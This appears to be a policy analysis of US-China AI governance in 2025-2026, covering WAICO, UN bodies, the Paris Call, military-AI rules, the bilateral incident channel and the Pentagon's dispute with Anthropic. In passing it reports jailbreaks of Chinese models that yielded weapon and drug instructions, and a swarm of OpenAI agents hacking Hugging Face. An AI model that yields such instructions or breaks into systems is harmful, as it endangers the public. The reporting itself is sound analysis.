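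A limit on downloadable models would be a much stronger signal. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Free downloads are also one of China's main ways of winning foreign users, so a government that only wanted influence would be reluctant to restrict them. Colville notes that Xi promised more open-source cooperation when he promoted WAICO at a summit of Pacific countries in 2025, and thinks this rules out a reversal. China's best model was still downloadable in December 2026. Publishing weights also lets foreigners examine Chinese models without permission, as the American government did with DeepSeek's. But China benefits commercially from publishing them, so its acceptance of this scrutiny is weak evidence of good faith.

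Letting foreign experts test a model before its release would be more convincing, and it would require a sacrifice, since the testers would learn how far behind the developer was. Chinese companies have been less visible than American ones even in public discussion. On the day of the Security Council's September meeting, Zhang relayed reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, were expected to brief members. The outside speakers Xinhua named afterwards were the scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It is unclear why no Chinese company spoke, so we can conclude little from their absence.

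### Two readings of China's concern

Wong and Fedasiuk think China's diplomacy on AI governance is part of the competition. A country that writes the standards can help its own companies sell abroad and raise costs for their rivals. They suggest that China benefits even if its engagement is mostly for show, because developing countries come to see it as a provider of public goods. They want Washington to take part in international talks on AI instead of treating them as a threat to its sovereignty.

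Colville relies more on how Chinese models behave. Using a simple trick that OpenAI had long since blocked, the China Media Project got DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. This took about five minutes, whereas some of the models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested took up to seven hours to crack. Colville also describes a company that moved into self-driving cars in June 2025 and planned to have 70,000 on the road by 2027. Within months, one of its test vehicles had run over two pedestrians, even though China already had safety standards for such cars. He thinks officials and companies often put growth ahead of safety when the two conflict.

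These were informal tests of 2025 models, and weak safeguards may reflect a lack of skill or money rather than a lack of concern. Still, Chinese developers work hard to keep their chatbots from discussing forbidden political subjects, because the state insists on it. They were less thorough about anthrax, which suggests that the state had pressed them less on weapons, although blocking a known list of topics is easier than blocking every route to a weapon.

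Colville's most direct evidence of motive is an official commentary on an earlier version of the safety framework, which said the framework would "gain international trust" and prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad. That motive is compatible with real concern about safety. Aircraft makers want safety certificates so that they can sell aircraft, and they still have to build safe ones. But buyers trust the certificates because someone other than the manufacturer does the checking, and China has not yet clearly accepted outside checks for AI.

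On the other side, Colville quotes an article in *Nature* that described China as leading the world in AI governance and urged other countries to join WAICO. The best support for this view comes from what Chinese leaders have told their own officials. The party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety oversight in July 2024, and the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI among the dangers that officials should prepare for. Two months later, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought risks never encountered before and called for early warning and emergency response. Xi had less reason to feign concern to his own officials than to the UN, although the government publicised his remarks. The party also has an obvious interest in keeping AI systems under control, because its rule depends on control.

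Chinese leaders may sincerely fear some AI accidents and still care more about growth, influence and political control. If so, they are most believable when they propose rules that also serve those aims, such as human command of weapons or a channel for reporting accidents, and least believable when they ask for limits that their own companies have not yet had to obey.

### Where third states have put their names

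In 2026, speeches to the UN General Assembly by 128 countries and other participants mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Many had already backed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other interested groups meet each year. A UN advisory group proposed both in 2024, Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the General Assembly created them by consensus in August 2025.

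In February 2026, China and many American allies voted for the panel, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. But 74 members abstained or did not vote, so the result is better evidence of American isolation than of enthusiasm for the panel. Its supporters also disagreed about how it should work. CSIS reports that many Western governments wanted independent experts, while many developing countries wanted states to shape its membership. In September the panel published its own account of the swarm of OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, which gave countries without advanced laboratories a source other than OpenAI or a government.

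Some governments asked for more. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), led by the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland, they sought mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission had signed by 21 September, including those of Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries by the next day.

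France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the time the Dutch government published *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) a day later. Five of the nine governments had also signed the September call.

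The signatories of the Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, rapid alerts about serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training. But they agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which is weaker than the mandatory testing many governments had requested in September. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The drafters may have accepted softer wording to get the companies to sign. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, nor did any Chinese company.

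Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres urged governments at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that they first agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres cannot oblige any government to act, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the deadline.

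China had a chance to endorse the deadline and independent oversight at the Security Council debate. Fu again supported the UN as the main channel and criticised technological barriers, but Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) does not report him accepting either. A state news agency would have had good reason to report it if he had.

Participants at the summit in Barbados supported keeping advanced models under human control, but the summit's formal appeal was for investment in AI capacity in the Global South. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Many poorer countries will therefore have limited interest in safety rules that come without access to the technology.

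### Whether American refusals moved anyone

| Initiative | Governments behind it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel, February 2026 vote | 117 | Against | In favour |
| WAICO, July 2026 | 29 at signing, 38 by November | Not a member | Founder and host |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 or 21, and the European Commission | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 on the first day, 9 by the next | Did not sign | Did not sign |

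WAICO's growth is weak evidence that American refusals pushed countries towards China. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela would have sided with Beijing anyway, and others may have joined mainly for the training. Xi also launched his governance initiative in 2023, when Washington still supported international efforts on AI safety. The membership of Brazil and Indonesia is more informative because they have close ties with both powers, but it does not show that they prefer Chinese safety rules. For Kazakhstan's government, at least, joining WAICO did not mean choosing a side, since its president praised the organisation at its launch and signed the Norwegian and Finnish call two months later.

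The evidence for a shift towards middle powers is somewhat stronger. Together, the September and November texts have the support of at least 24 countries, including every G7 member except the United States and Italy. Most are American allies, and they went ahead without the United States on a subject where they would once have expected it to lead. But the American position may not be why they acted. The September call cites AI systems that had recently got around safeguards and broken into real-world systems. Those incidents might have led to a similar text under a more cooperative American president, who might also have signed it.

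Support for a text also does not provide the power to carry it out. The companies that build the most advanced models are mostly American and Chinese, and none of the four initiatives can compel them to do anything. Middle powers could change this by requiring tests before a model enters their markets, as the EU already does to some extent. If they do not, the American refusals will in practice have left nobody in charge.

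Better evidence would come from decisions that require third states to give something up. WAICO's members would show real Chinese influence over the rules if they copied Chinese testing standards into their own laws when American or European ones were available, but not if they only sent trainees to Shanghai. A government's support for the September call would be more convincing if that government delayed a popular model that had failed a test. Researchers could also compare countries' positions before and after particular American refusals to see whether those that had worked most closely with Washington on AI moved the most. The clearest test might come if a later American administration returned to the negotiations, since countries that had turned to Beijing only because Washington was absent would then have a reason to turn back.

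## What rivals have agreed on military AI and AI incidents

The United States and China did not join the texts that middle powers wrote in late 2026, but they have reached understandings with each other on military AI and AI accidents. Before that, the United States had spent more than a decade promoting rules for military AI while trying to gain an advantage from it.

### Rules the Pentagon wrote for itself

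The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development starts and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as human-supervised guns that protect a ship from a mass of incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

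The word "appropriate" gives commanders wide discretion. American diplomats have told other governments that human judgement does not require manual control, so an officer may exercise it by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. A competent military would want nearly all of the directive's requirements anyway, since unreliable weapons endanger the side that uses them. The directive does give outsiders a published standard they can hold the United States to, but the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time.

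Washington then offered similar rules to other governments. In February 2023 the State Department presented a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and it opened a revised version for endorsement that November. Endorsing governments agree to conduct legal reviews, train operators, test systems throughout their service and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is voluntary and created no body to check compliance.

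The February draft also included a request that states keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The State Department dropped it from the November version, although the United States had already adopted the rule for itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The omission is odd because human control is about the easiest promise a nuclear power can make.

### Fewer American signatures

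| Text | Governments in favour | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague summit, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Sponsor | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul summit, September 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | In favour | Abstained |
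| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | Against | Abstained |
| Declaration, A Coruña summit, February 2026 | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The three summits are part of a series on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the third, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which they want responsible rules but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries advance.

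At the United Nations, the United States supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 but opposed one in 2025. In 2025 it also voted against a resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems, although its policy on human control of nuclear weapons had not changed, as far as outsiders could tell. The new administration disliked the forum and the prospect of a treaty, much as Kratsios had told the Security Council. But governments that had endorsed the Political Declaration at Washington's request could reasonably wonder whether the United States still cared about it.

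China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a 2022 paper, however, Chinese diplomats described the weapons they considered unacceptable as lethal, free of human involvement from start to finish, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to develop in ways people did not expect. Hardly any general would want a weapon with all of these features, so a ban based on that definition would not affect China's drone programmes.

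The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons before a review conference in November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so any of them, including the United States, Russia and China, can block a result. The United States has argued that the existing laws of war are enough. A government in that position can take part for years, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is doing so in good faith.

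### From one sentence in Lima to talks in Washington

The rivals have found it easier to agree bilaterally. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. The statement was short, covered one decision and created no way to check compliance, and officials from the two countries had held only one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva that May. But both governments included the nuclear commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, telling their own publics and the world that they accepted the same rule.

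Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), they agreed to start government talks on AI, the first under Trump. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was optimistic, crediting the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for discussion. Liu was more guarded in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. She compared the two governments' accounts and found that both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. The Americans had advertised deals, while the Chinese had advertised a doctrine, and she called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

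Ambiguity can help two leaders reach an agreement, but it also lets commentators on each side offer their own account of the motives behind it. Asia Times reported that before the September talks, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared losing the AI race. This is the risk Weisiger saw in appearing eager for arms control. It also shows how the American habit of describing AI as a race affects how Chinese audiences interpret an American request, since asking to slow down in a race suggests difficulty keeping up.

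The first session took place in the United States shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said it was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American preparations. Trade officials can meet often and both presidents listen to them, which probably made the dialogue easier to start. But the arrangement places discussions of dangerous AI beside tariffs and farm purchases, so either government may be tempted to trade one issue for another or to cancel a session during a dispute over chips.

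### Comparing the texts on the dialogue and the incident channel

After the September summit, each government published a list of results. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, in which AI is seventh.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
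|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |

The two accounts match closely in substance, which is good evidence that the governments did agree to create both the dialogue and the channel, but the names differ. The White House reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese list kept "AI", and so did China's account of the next summit. Nobody seems to intend the usual technical meaning of "super intelligence", which would limit the channel as the White House describes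 it to systems far beyond human ability and leave it with nothing to report today. The difference still matters because the White House announced a joint decision that the Chinese text does not reflect.

The two governments differed more in how they explained their relationship. Both texts call for stability based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then told reporters that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). By that definition, the United States would have given up its declared aim of unchallenged dominance when it agreed to fairness, which no American official has suggested. Wang also said the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other", which in practice would mean an end to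 chip controls. Beijing can now accuse Washington of breaking their understanding, even though Washington never accepted Beijing's interpretation of it.

The incident channel is a process norm, and its usefulness depends on details that neither text contains. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. These details would have mattered earlier in the year, when a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into outside computers. The damage was small, the victims were not Chinese, and a private company was responsible. A broad rule would have required Washington to tell Beijing about the break-in, and so to describe the abilities of an advanced American system, while a rule limited to accidents that threaten the other country would have required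 nothing until much greater harm was likely.

The country leading in AI has particular reasons to prefer the narrow rule. Its newest models are the most likely to fail in ways nobody has seen before, so it would send more reports than it received, and its rival would learn something about frontier AI from each one. The country behind also has a reason to avoid reporting accidents, because they would expose the weakness of its safeguards. If no reports came, neither government could tell whether the other was hiding accidents or had none to report.

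The channel would be more valuable in a crisis, but the recipient would still have to believe the message. Suppose Chinese drones attack an American ship because of a software fault, and Beijing immediately reports an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would have reason to send the same message to gain a few minutes. Beijing could make its account believable by also revealing where the remaining drones were and how to jam them, because a deliberate attacker would lose the use of those drones by doing so. An agreed procedure for sharing such information would add more credibility than the telephone line itself.

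A crisis line is also useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had also suspended several military talks the previous August, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. Chinese officials treat cutting off contact as a way to express displeasure, whereas Americans tend to want contact most when relations are worst. A promise by Beijing to keep the military line open during a dispute would therefore be a real concession. The Chinese list from September adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments agreed to accelerate this work, and that the summit brought no major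 breakthrough.

### Bessent's account of November, and China's

On 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue should help prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. After returning, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added in the same sentence that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and a little later said the rule meant that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne reports that he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

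China's account does not confirm it. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua reports this as Xi's statement, not as an agreement between the two presidents, and does not mention weapons, military decisions or operations. The only new undertaking it attributes to both sides is a plan to map out how to build a stable relationship.

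Other reports add little. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to set up minimum guardrails but does not connect them with military decisions. It also relays Trump's remark that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military rule would work.

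China's silence may have an innocent explanation. Chinese officials may think Xi's broader sentence covers the point, or may not want a foreign finance minister to describe what the People's Liberation Army can do. Trump and Xi may also have each expressed support for human control, and Bessent may have described this shared view as an agreement. The White House's claim about the term "super intelligence" makes this last explanation more plausible.

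The rule agreed in Lima in 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. The 2026 rule would cover far more, but the clearest description of it comes from the US treasury secretary, in a television interview. If China were accused of breaking the rule, its diplomats could deny that it exists. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A single sentence confirming the rule in both governments' accounts of that meeting would remove much of the doubt.

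On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That fits the administration's preference for dealing with governments individually. But a private understanding between two presidents falls short of advocating an international norm, because it creates no duty for India, Iran or Turkey and sets no published standard.

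### Whether the rule has "nothing to do with competition"

Bessent's claim is right about the part of the race he usually has in mind. Keeping an officer in the chain of command doesn't slow the training of a new model, cost an American company a sale, or reveal any secrets. American officials can therefore seek AI superiority and sincerely support a rule that covers only the decision to start a war or launch a nuclear weapon.

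The claim fails where speed decides who wins. Consider a ship that faces 60 drones arriving over two minutes, with invented figures. Its software needs two seconds to deal with each one, and an officer needs ten seconds to make a decision:

| Human role | Drones stopped | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| The software acts alone | 60 | 0 |
| The officer authorises the whole defence once | 55 | 5 |
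| The officer approves every target | 12 | 48 |

A ship whose officer must approve every target loses the battle, while approving the whole defence once delays the ship by ten seconds. If one navy stops requiring approval for every target, its opponent will be under heavy pressure to do the same, even if neither wanted this at the start. The security dilemma applies here as it does to weapons, because a faster defence also protects a fleet that is attacking.

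The country with the better AI systems also gives up more under a strict rule, because it gains more from letting them act alone. If the United States is ahead in military AI, it would sacrifice more than China by accepting such a rule, so its acceptance would be fairly strong evidence of commitment and China's would be weaker evidence. By saying "major", Bessent described a rule that spares the leader most of that sacrifice. The rule can't both be easy to reconcile with superiority and restrain the weapons in which superiority matters most.

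On 10 November Bessent himself had spoken of showing how two nations can "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". That description was more accurate, because competition and the responsibilities of leadership would not need reconciling if they were unrelated.

### What would count as a breach

Bessent's different phrasings would give different answers in the cases that soldiers are likely to meet:

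| What happens | "Any military decisions" | No "major military operation" without a human | The 2024 nuclear statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches a nuclear missile | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Software starts a large conventional attack | Breach | Breach | Outside the rule |
| A general orders an attack and software chooses the targets | Breach, unless a person takes part in each choice | Allowed | Outside the rule |
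| An automatic defence fires at incoming drones | Breach, unless a person takes part | Probably allowed | Outside the rule |
| An officer approves a computer's list of conventional targets without time to read it | Allowed | Allowed | Outside the rule |

The last row is the most troubling because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may add nothing but a signature. Even a president deciding on nuclear retaliation would depend on warnings that software had sorted and ranked. The 2024 statement covers the final decision but not the information a leader would base it on. A better rule would specify what the person must know, how long they must have to consider it, and whether they can refuse.

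Neither government could easily detect a breach. A satellite can record a missile launch, but it can't show whether an officer or a program gave the order. Inspectors would need to see the software and command procedures, which could expose secrets, the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. Intelligence agencies might learn of a violation from an intercepted message or a defector, and an accident might expose one, but only after the event.

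This matters less for nuclear launches than it seems to, because a country that hands control of its nuclear weapons to software endangers itself first. Its rival can rely on that self-interest without inspections. Self-interest is a much weaker safeguard for autonomous drones, because breaking the rule may win a battle. The two powers could make the rule more believable by starting with exchanges that expose few secrets. Each could publish its own version of Directive 3000.09, name the officials who must approve an attack, and explain to the other how its forces would recognise and stop a malfunctioning system. China has published no equivalent of the directive, so publishing one would show more willingness from Beijing than from Washington.

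### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic, an American company, tried to hold its own government to a similar rule. It had supplied its model Claude to the Defense Department, including for classified work. In early 2026 the department told AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no human involved, and offered to help with research to improve them.

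Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline at the end of February. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. In March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which it noted was illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a supplier set such limits. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know that software will work in the middle of an operation. A government may refuse a limit imposed by a contractor but accept the same limit in an agreement that also binds its rival.

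OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's deadline. The contract language it published also addresses surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it ties the limits on weapons to existing law and policy, including Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon was willing to state the norm but not to let anyone outside the government enforce it. It can change its own directive, whereas it would have needed Anthropic's consent to change Anthropic's terms.

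Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, in court, and the results conflict. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The rulings concern how far the government may go in punishing a supplier that asks for human control of autonomous weapons, and neither court had to decide whether those weapons need it.

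Chinese officials could reasonably expect Washington to interpret the November rule on human involvement in "major military actions" narrowly. The administration praised such involvement after spending most of the year fighting Anthropic, which wanted a human involved in each weapon's choice of targets. Those positions are compatible only if the rule is narrow. Allies and third states have a further reason for concern, because even Anthropic's proposed limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

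The dispute also shows an advantage the United States has as a negotiating partner. Its reluctance is on the public record because a company could refuse the Pentagon, publish its reasons and sue. A Chinese developer that refused the People's Liberation Army could not safely do any of this, so American officials have no comparable case for judging how Beijing would interpret the same rule.
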